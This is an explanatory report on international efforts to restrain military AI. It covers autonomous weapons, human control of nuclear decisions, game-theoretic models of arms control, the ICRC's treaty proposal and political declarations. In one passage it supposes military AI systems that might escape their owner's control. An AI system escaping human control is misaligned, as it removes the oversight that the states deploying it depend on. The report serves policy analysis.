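# International cooperation on restraining military AI

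## What military AI is and the ways states can limit it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether in weapons or in planning, surveillance and supply. Governments disagree about whether and how to limit it. On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two days later, however, a UN conference in Geneva closed without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

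Both meetings were about restraint. A state shows restraint when it does not develop, field or use a military capability it could have, or uses it only within limits. Some governments and scholars want a treaty that requires restraint. Others would accept public promises, or expect rivals to hold back without any agreement as long as each can watch the other. Sceptics would not rely on restraint at all. Much of the disagreement depends on which military uses of AI people have in mind.

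### The military uses of AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russia's Lancet, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe it as widely deployed in Ukraine and reportedly capable of AI-based targeting. They also list Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu as deployed. Such autonomy is older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, uses a simple tracking function to find radar and behaves predictably. Newer weapons that depend on machine learning have more autonomy and, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, can fail in new ways. They can perform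 much worse in surroundings unlike those they were trained in, and a patrol robot on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack.

A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who makes the formal decision. The US military's Project Maven and the Israeli military's Lavender are deployed examples, used for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. The human may add little to that decision. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of a US–China expert dialogue, writes in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the person's part in many systems nominally under human control amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Some loitering munitions also blur the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons, because they can switch between waiting for a human's authorisation and acting on their own.

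AI in nuclear command is software that helps to detect an attack, advise leaders or carry their orders. One example would be a program that reads sensor data for signs of incoming missiles and recommends a response. In 2024 Xi and the then US president, Joe Biden, committed their countries to keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. That commitment covers only the decision, so it still allows software to supply the warning or the advice. Colin Kahl, an American member of the same dialogue, would add a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

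Military AI also includes support functions such as logistics, where software might forecast which vehicles will need spare parts and plan the deliveries. Sun would allow some logistics and surveillance systems to run with no human in the loop, because speed matters there and a mistake does not directly kill anyone. For nuclear command and target identification, Sun wants a person either "in the loop", so that the system waits for approval, or "on the loop", supervising and able to step in.

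Current proposals cover different kinds of military AI, and none covers logistics. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target human beings. Such a ban would not cover surveillance, nuclear command software, or software that gives an officer a list of targets to approve. The Shenzhen understanding is broader in subject but, according to Bessent, concerns "major" military actions, so it may not cover a single drone strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would classify systems by their behaviour. They propose closer oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work, carries the risks peculiar to it, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without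 a human supervisor. This would include Lavender but not the Harpy.

### What a limit can cover

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements to control the "research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons, their features or the ways forces apply them. Existing agreements apply at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep states from gaining access to the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions allow access to the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed production but capped the number of weapons. Other rules restrict only how forces may use a weapon in war.

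AI is hardest to control in its early stages, because civilian companies and universities do most of the research and the same methods serve hospitals and armies. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". The states of that period did sign agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft, but these restricted particular weapons or uses and did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

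States can avoid restricting civilian research by limiting the fielding or use of weapons instead. But a force that already owns a weapon can use it at short notice, so a limit on use has to hold when the temptation to break it is greatest. A limit on production, by contrast, has some of its effect in peacetime.

A rule can also restrict weapons by their purpose. The best-known example comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva for more than ten years. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The CCW's Protocol IV prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't limit a laser's power, and armies may still use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily.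 *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the ban's success partly to this narrowness, since the ban barely reduces armies' effectiveness. The ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for a narrow rule on AI, but a weak one for a rule against something armies badly want.

### The three forms of limit

A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, include inspections. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, but they require states to be open about eliminating their stockpiles.

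A political commitment is an explicit public promise between states that creates no legal obligation. Examples include the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain classes of missile, and the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. States can make or drop such promises quickly.

In tacit coordination, states restrain themselves without an explicit agreement, by watching and responding to each other's conduct. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War. Because it depends on observation, tacit coordination is far better suited to limiting forces' visible deployments and actions than to limiting laboratory research. One form of restraint can also develop into another, since a practice that states maintain for long enough and come to accept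 as law can become customary international law, which binds without a treaty.

Lamberth and Scharre doubt that the treaty is the strongest of the three. They find that legal status "seems to have little impact" on whether a limit succeeds. States used poison gas in the First World War despite treaty law, while some informal limits have held. On their reading, states comply because of reciprocity, meaning that each side keeps a limit while the other does and answers a breach in kind. A formal text helps mostly by making clear what each side expects. The historical cases support this view but cannot quite settle the question, because states choose the form to suit the problem. If governments insist on a treaty mainly where they fear cheating, treaties will look no better than promises even if they do some good.

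### Three games

If states keep to a limit because of reciprocity, then much depends on what each side stands to gain by breaking it. Scholars of international relations often study this with two-player games in which each player chooses between two actions. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are illustrative.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, deploying alone brings the best result and restraining alone the worst.

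| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A deploys** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets a payoff of 5 by deploying and 3 by restraining. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

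Military AI fits this game if a state that deploys it alone gains more than it would from mutual restraint, and if a state that holds back alone is worse off than in an arms race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game scenarios for testing the safety of AI models, includes a scenario with this structure. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with the country's main rival over autonomous strike drones, which the state's laboratories are already flying as prototypes. A verifiable limit would keep the two states roughly equal, while racing ahead as the rival complied would bring a decisive advantage in the air. Because the scenario stipulates its payoffs, it illustrates how military AI could fit the game but isn't evidence that it does.

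But officials do reason like this. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money to no effect. The memorandum recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which, as Jervis remarks, strongly biased the analysis.

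The **assurance game**, or stag hunt, differs only in that each state does better under mutual restraint than by deploying alone. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag, but any of whom may leave to chase a passing rabbit.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

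Here A wants to restrain if B restrains and to deploy if B deploys, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for A if the chance that B will restrain is at least one in three. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −10, as it might for a state that could lose a war in a day, A needs to be about 85 per cent sure that B will restrain. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind what he calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do.

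Military AI is an assurance game only if a state that deploys it alone ends up worse off than under mutual restraint. That could be so if the systems are unreliable enough to start a war nobody wanted, or if they might escape their owner's control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI that matches human abilities in general. Once the payoffs include the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation, mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 on the paper's scale and exceeds the payoff for racing alone, which turns the race into an assurance game, or stag hunt. The result depends on governments coming to see the dangers that way. It may also weaken for particular weapons, because as engineers make an autonomous drone more reliable, its owner has less to fear from it and more to gain from being the only one to have it.

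In the **coordination game** neither side has anything to gain from a breach. Each only wants to do the same as the other.

| | B follows rule 1 | B follows rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows rule 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A follows rule 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two uncrewed naval vessels that meet at sea are in roughly this position, at least in peacetime. Both navies want to avoid a collision or a mistaken shot, and using the same signals and distances matters more than which ones they choose. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for such vessels, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Even without talks, two sides may settle on a focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. They may still disagree over which rule to adopt if different rules suit each side's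 ships, but once a rule is in place, neither side wants to abandon it.

Researchers have argued about how much of world politics each game describes. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, recounts that earlier writers thought problems like the prisoner's dilemma were harder and more fundamental than problems like choosing telecommunications standards. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the single problem of cooperation, since some coordination problems have very different properties. This matters for AI because a government that sees every proposal as a prisoner's dilemma will demand inspections even for a rule that states would follow in their own interest, such as one on ships' signals.

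### When the game repeats

States interact repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B play it repeatedly, and that each gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1 relative to the present one. A government has a low *w* if it cares little about later years or doubts that the contest will last. Suppose also that both begin with restraint and a single breach permanently ends cooperation.

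A state that keeps to the limit receives 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*) in all. A state that breaks it receives 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and hence

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from a breach, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between deploying alone and an arms race. The limit holds at a weight of 0.6, where restraint is worth 7.5 and a breach 6.5. It fails at 0.4, where restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7.

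The weight that states must place on future rounds depends on the technology. If deploying alone yields 9 instead of 5, the weight must reach 0.75. If an arms race is more dangerous, so that mutual deployment yields −1, a weight of one third is enough. Secrecy raises the required weight to about 0.71 if a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, because the cheater collects 5 twice. If deploying alone wins the contest outright, the reasoning no longer applies, because there is no later round in which to punish the cheater.

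Even where the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to deploy in every round, its best reply is to deploy too, and the two can stay in an arms race however patient they are. The repeated dilemma has in effect become an assurance game, and Jervis analyses the two games in similar terms. Under the rule that one breach ends all cooperation, a drone that strikes the wrong target because of a software fault could end a limit that both governments wanted to keep. A more forgiving rule would let the limit survive such an accident, but it would also reduce the penalty for deliberate cheating.

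Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats payoffs as something states can try to change. According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint, lose less if the other side cheats, gain less from cheating themselves, lose more from a mutual race, or have better reason to expect the other side to cooperate. A cheap defence against drones would help in two of these ways, by protecting a state that held back and reducing what the other side could gain by cheating. Inspections and public promises mainly affect what each side expects the other to do.

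Different uses of AI probably correspond to different games. Strike drones look most like the prisoner's dilemma, and the conduct of uncrewed ships looks most like a coordination game. Nuclear command may be closer to an assurance game, because a machine that could launch by mistake also endangers its owner. However, a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see some value in automatic retaliation. The payoffs depend on what governments believe a weapon will do, often before anyone has used it in a war, so they can't be inferred from the hardware. Lamberth and Scharre note that many militaries regard AI as "game-changing", and a state that believes this will place a high value on deploying a weapon when its rivals do not, whether or not the weapon proves to be that useful.

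## The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a binding treaty believe that law can change what governments expect of each other and how much they want a weapon. They include the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres; Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are among the states that agree.

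These supporters accept that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, but they object that governments interpret its general rules differently. The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* therefore presents new rules as a preventive measure and a way to "clarify and strengthen existing law". Delegates made similar arguments at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand said that a treaty would set common standards, strengthen compliance and endure.

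### Prohibitions and restrictions

Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions, such as calling off an attack that has become unlawful. A soldier aiming a rifle makes these judgements about one target at one moment. The user of an autonomous weapon relies on a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of armoured vehicle, and cannot know exactly what will match it, or where or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the user must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That may be possible for a munition that searches for warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but it is much harder for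 one that searches for vehicles over a city for a day.

The ICRC proposes to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others. One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they function and what effects they will have. A weapon may be unpredictable because of its design, for example if machine learning keeps changing its behaviour after activation. Predictability may also depend on where the weapon is used, so one that is predictable in a desert might not be in a town.

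The other prohibition would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection at once, but a sensor may not detect the change. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST also raised a moral objection, saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

States have worked on their own text in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The table compares the ICRC's proposal with the group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*.

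| | Red Cross proposal | Expert group's draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibition | Prohibition on use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires |
| Weapons that target people | Prohibition | No separate prohibition |
| Types of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships | Limits on types of target, and use only against "military objects" |
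| Duration, area and number of strikes | Limits on each | Limits on each |
| Civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | A defined perimeter, to make harm to civilians less likely |
| Supervision | A person able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible; otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both; no significant change to the mission without human intervention |

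The draft stayed closer to existing law. Its prohibitions largely restated that law, and it introduced the operational limits with "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, asked for another set of recommendations, on matters such as testing and legal review, to become requirements.

The version the group adopted in September was weaker. It still called for human control and judgement but, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), no longer mentioned predictability or the design and development of weapons. Brazil's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the text also did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standards. A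 treaty based on the September text might therefore add little to existing law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the November conference did not settle even the legal status of a future instrument.

The ICRC's version would change more, but it would not ban all autonomous weapons. Armed forces could keep using them as they mostly do now, against incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a person supervising. It would constrain newer weapons that search for soldiers, or for vehicles near towns, and armies may want these most.

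### How a treaty could make reciprocity work

Liberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate more often if they create shared rules and regular meetings, even without a world government to enforce the rules. Robert Keohane developed it in *After Hegemony* (1984), and Robert Axelrod and Keohane applied it to a range of cases in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). On their account, cooperation still depends on reciprocity, which institutions make more reliable.

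They do so partly by defining a breach. A state can answer a violation in kind only if it can recognise one, and without an agreed definition it may punish conduct that the other side thought permissible. With the earlier payoffs, mutual restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs a weight *w* of at least 0.5 on the next round. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* that one side mistakes permitted conduct for a breach and cooperation ends. Restraint then survives to the next round only with probability 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes

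*w*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5.

If such a mistake happens one time in five, *w* must be at least 0.625. Under a vague definition, two governments with a weight of 0.6 will therefore lose a limit they could have kept under a clear definition.

The September text may not provide that clarity. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the text's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a combination of weapons and components can do. In a network where different sensors can pass data to different weapons, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as an autonomous weapon.

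A treaty can also provide information, for example by requiring states to report on their weapons and answer each other's questions. This can help states detect cheating earlier, which leaves less to gain from it. But the December draft included little of this. It encouraged a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews and left each state to investigate incidents through its own internal procedures. Negotiators would have to add much more for the treaty to help in the way the theory describes.

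Regular meetings and rules on withdrawal can make states give more weight to the future, an effect Axelrod and Keohane call the "shadow of the future". A party that leaves the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it must keep to the rules until the war is over. A political commitment has no such delay, so rivals have less reason to count on future cooperation.

Linking issues makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that partners respond to a breach by also cutting cooperation on something else, such as joint weapons projects, and that this lowers the cheater's payoff in every later round from 1 to 0. The required weight then falls from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Reputation can have a similar effect without deliberate punishment, if a government that breaks one agreement finds it harder to make others. How much it loses is uncertain. George Downs and Michael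 Jones, in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), argue that states have several reputations, so a state that cheats on a weapons treaty might lose little credibility in trade.

These arguments support explicit agreements, but it is much less clear that they support binding ones. Governments can also define a breach, exchange information and schedule meetings under a political commitment. Law mainly adds the delay on withdrawal, approval by parliaments where constitutions require it, and rules that armies write into their manuals and courts can apply. Lamberth and Scharre found that legal status seems to matter little, which suggests that these additions are modest. Axelrod and Keohane also recognised that military affairs are less favourable to cooperation than trade, because of the danger of surprise attack.

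### How stigma could reach states outside the treaty

Institutionalism explains why members might keep to a treaty, but the states that worry supporters most may never join. Norm theory holds that a shared standard of proper conduct can restrain them too. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price asked why gas became taboo when high explosives, which also kill and maim horribly, did not. He argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited military value fully explained the difference, and that part of the answer was legal history. In 1899 states at The Hague renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before such shells were an established weapon. This set gas apart as a category whose users had to justify themselves. Armies broke the rule in the First World War, but the category survived and later diplomats could build on it.

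Nina Tannenwald made a related argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because some of the country's opponents had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald found that American officials increasingly saw using the weapons as unacceptable, under pressure from protest movements and non-nuclear states and sometimes out of personal conviction. By the Gulf War of 1991 they barely considered it, even though no treaty prohibited the United States from doing so.

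A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect even a state that rejects it. It would mark certain weapons as illegitimate, and a government that used them would have to explain itself to allies, voters and neutral states. Allies that had joined the treaty might refuse to operate alongside those weapons, and manufacturers might see them as a commercial risk. In time, officers might stop asking for them, and an army that has not bought or trained with a weapon cannot easily start using it in a crisis.

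Some governments seem to take this possibility seriously. India's delegate told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, a request that would make little sense if stigma had no effect.

But the nuclear case also weakens the argument for a treaty, since the taboo that Tannenwald describes grew without a legal ban on use. The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki strengthened that taboo, and autonomous weapons have no comparable event. Supporters of a treaty hope that law could start a similar taboo without such an event.

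### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters most often cite the CCW's Protocol IV, which states adopted in Vienna in October 1995, as the precedent for such early action. It bans the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone, but it does not ban their development or production. The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, with a threshold of 20/200 on the standard eye chart, measured with both eyes.

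The protocol defines the banned lasers by their purpose because armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these could also injure eyes. A limit on power could have banned useful equipment while allowing a weaker device built to blind. The protocol therefore exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use, including attacks on optical equipment, but requires armies to take all feasible precautions against it.

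Defining a weapon by its purpose makes agreement easier but creates a loophole. A state can claim that its laser is for disabling sensors, and evidence of the designers' intent may be secret. The 1899 rule on gas shells had a similar weakness, since it did not cover the gas that German troops released from cylinders in 1915.

Several things helped the laser ban to pass. The ICRC had held expert meetings on the injuries and the law from 1989, and it could describe a specific harm that most people find horrifying. Sweden pressed for a protocol. The United States had its own laser programmes and at first resisted, but it changed its policy in September 1995, after campaigners had publicised the programmes. By then, a Chinese company was offering a laser that could damage eyes, so American officials also had reason to fear for their troops. Above all, armies gave up little by accepting the ban,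 since they had other ways to disable a soldier.

The comparison fits the proposed treaty's ban on weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", which also identifies weapons by their purpose and leaves similar technology available for use against objects. The ICRC notes that bans on anti-personnel weapons did not prevent states from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers for use against equipment. The ban on unpredictable weapons has no such parallel, because predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the place, the user and the task, whereas a laser designed to blind has the same purpose wherever an army uses it.

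In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed by following the model of the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. Each of those campaigns targeted a distinct type of weapon that caused a characteristic injury. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and an autonomous drone inflicts the same wounds as a remotely piloted one. The claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians may also weaken as the technology improves. Rosert and Sauer recommended relying more on arguments about human dignity and asking states to accept a positive duty to keep humans in control.

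Their objection is strong against a simple ban on "killer robots", but weaker against the current proposal. The ICRC's restrictions apply to how armies use a function, and even the watered-down September text includes human control. Sauer told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's recommendation of binding rules was "potentially game-changing", because its positions had greatly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and landmines. But a change of message cannot remove the largest difference between the cases, which is that armies expected to lose little by giving up blinding lasers, while many expect to gain a good deal from autonomous weapons.

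### The problem of legislating early

Lawmakers who regulate a technology in advance can misjudge it. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that there was no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit. Singapore's delegate regarded binding law as the gold standard, but not if it came too early. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI advances so quickly that it may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

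States tried to restrain an earlier military technology at The Hague in 1899, when they banned the dropping of explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years, arguing that later aircraft might be accurate enough to strike military targets and spare lives. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia were among the powers that declined to sign.

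Supporters of a treaty can answer part of the objection by basing its rules on effects and control, which do not depend on a particular technology. In 1907 states required certain automatic sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, a rule that would still make sense for a drone. The ban on unpredictable weapons would also adjust as engineering improves, because it would stop applying to a system once users could predict its effects. But the ban on targeting people would still apply to a machine that had become better than a frightened soldier at recognising surrender. Supporters would then have to defend the ban with the moral argument that no machine should select a human being to kill, which someone who judges weapons only by the number of civilians they harm would have no reason to accept.

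The other reply is that waiting makes weapons harder to restrain. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people do not know enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change. Once an army has bought a weapon, trained with it and built its plans around it, giving it up means finding a replacement and trusting rivals to give it up too. The ICRC says the most successful humanitarian bans came before weapons reached the battlefield, and cites the bans on blinding lasers and, in 1868, on certain exploding bullets.

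However, early bans may have succeeded because states did not much want the weapons. Russia had developed the exploding bullet but was willing to give it up when it proposed the 1868 ban. The 1899 rules on balloons and gas shells were also early, and neither held once armies saw a use for the weapon. Acting early probably makes a weapon easier to give up, but it can't stop states from wanting a useful one.

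Much of the proposal may also come too late to be preventive. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, is growing in several current wars. Campaigners cite this use as evidence that a treaty is urgent, but the more widespread it is, the less the blinding-laser precedent applies. The preventive argument is now strongest for weapons that armies do not yet use routinely, such as large swarms that hunt people without supervision.

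### What each theory predicts

If institutionalism is right, a treaty would mainly change how its members behave towards each other. They would bring suspected breaches to treaty meetings, respond in proportion and return to restraint after an accident. They would comply better with limits that are precisely defined and that other states can check. If a powerful member cheated openly and suffered no consequences, other members would soon cheat too. States that never joined would behave much as before, unless members offered them something in return for restraint.

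Norm theory predicts that a treaty will also change the behaviour of states that do not join. According to the theory, a government that uses a stigmatised weapon would conceal it, deny it or call it something else. Officials would reject the weapon even when it would help them and the enemy could not retaliate in kind. States unaffected by an open violation would still condemn it, and the norm may survive the violation, as the norm against gas did.

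Institutionalism and norm theory differ most clearly over a state outside the treaty that is fighting a weaker enemy and would gain from an autonomous weapon that hunts people. Under institutionalism, such a state has little reason to hold back, whereas norm theory predicts hesitation or secrecy. There is little sign yet of a stigma against autonomy itself, since a Russian delegate praised the weapons' advantages at a UN meeting. But the same delegate called human control important for obeying the law. If a stigma is forming, it is more likely to be against killing without human control. An early sign would be an army accused of such killing insisting that a person had been in charge.

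## The case for political commitments and confidence-building measures

The Red Cross proposal would have armies give up weapons that many of them want. Other analysts and several governments would begin with political commitments and confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and codes of conduct, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Analysts at the Brookings Institution in Washington and at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have made related proposals, and the Dutch and South Korean governments started a series of summits on the subject.

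These analysts think rivals that will not accept a treaty will accept such steps now. They also think the steps address the most likely way for military AI to cause a disaster, which is an accident or a misread signal between forces that did not want to fight.

### Accidents and misread signals

Patrols in disputed waters follow guidance that nobody could write out in full, such as Horowitz and Scharre's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A captain knows roughly what that means when a foreign vessel comes too close. An autonomous vessel follows its program even in situations its programmers never imagined, so it may fire where an officer would have waited.

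The other side must then judge why the vessel fired. Its country's leaders may have ordered the shot, a local commander may have chosen the wrong settings, or the software may have failed. Governments already face this problem with human crews, who sometimes exceed their orders, but with an autonomous vessel they cannot be sure that anyone intended the shot. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns of an underappreciated danger that governments will increasingly see system failures as hostile intent.

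A government may also be unable to stop a weapon it has released. Armies want autonomy partly so that vehicles can keep operating without a radio link, but then nobody can recall them when leaders agree to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

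If each military fears that the other will deploy first, both may cut short their testing and field weapons they don't trust, which could make all of this worse. Agreeing on better testing is harder than it might seem because, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge, shared standards would also make an adversary's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. A government has to decide whether it fears a rival's drones more when they work or when they malfunction.

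### Why rivals might accept a promise

Charles Lipson found in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that states often choose informal agreements over treaties because they are quicker to make, avoid ratification and are easier to change or abandon. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal added in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that softer commitments let states learn about a problem before they bind themselves. That suits AI fairly well, because rules written early may fit later weapons as badly as the 1899 rule on gas shells did.

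Confidence-building measures also require armies to give up little. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), call military AI the most tractable of the AI issues between the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. They contrast it with AI misuse, where China's surveillance of dissidents complicates any discussion, and with commercial AI, where the two countries' companies compete.

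Supporters disagree about how much to attempt. Stokes and Remler want officials to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice and to extend the talks to conventional weapons. Sun Chenghao, in the CISS collection, would rather strengthen principles that the two governments already share than rush into "substantive military dialogues". Sun suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle, and breaking nuclear operations into steps to find where AI adds risk. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic.

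*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments use their new AI talks to have experts exchange methods for testing and controlling AI models, instead of negotiating. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. This avoids the problem of trust, since neither side's safety depends on the other's promise. But it can produce only steps that each state would take alone, so it would not restrain a state that would hold back only if its rival did.

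### The multilateral declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee AI with high-consequence uses, and train personnel not to trust a system's output too readily. They also promise to give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections. An earlier version also covered human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one does not.

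Stokes and Remler report that 54 other countries support the declaration. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Its standing in Washington is uncertain because it dates from the Biden administration and the Trump administration has since declined to sign a similar text. In May 2026, Stokes and Remler nevertheless treated its principles as existing American policy and urged Trump to "refresh" them.

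The other main series of texts comes from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 55 by May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
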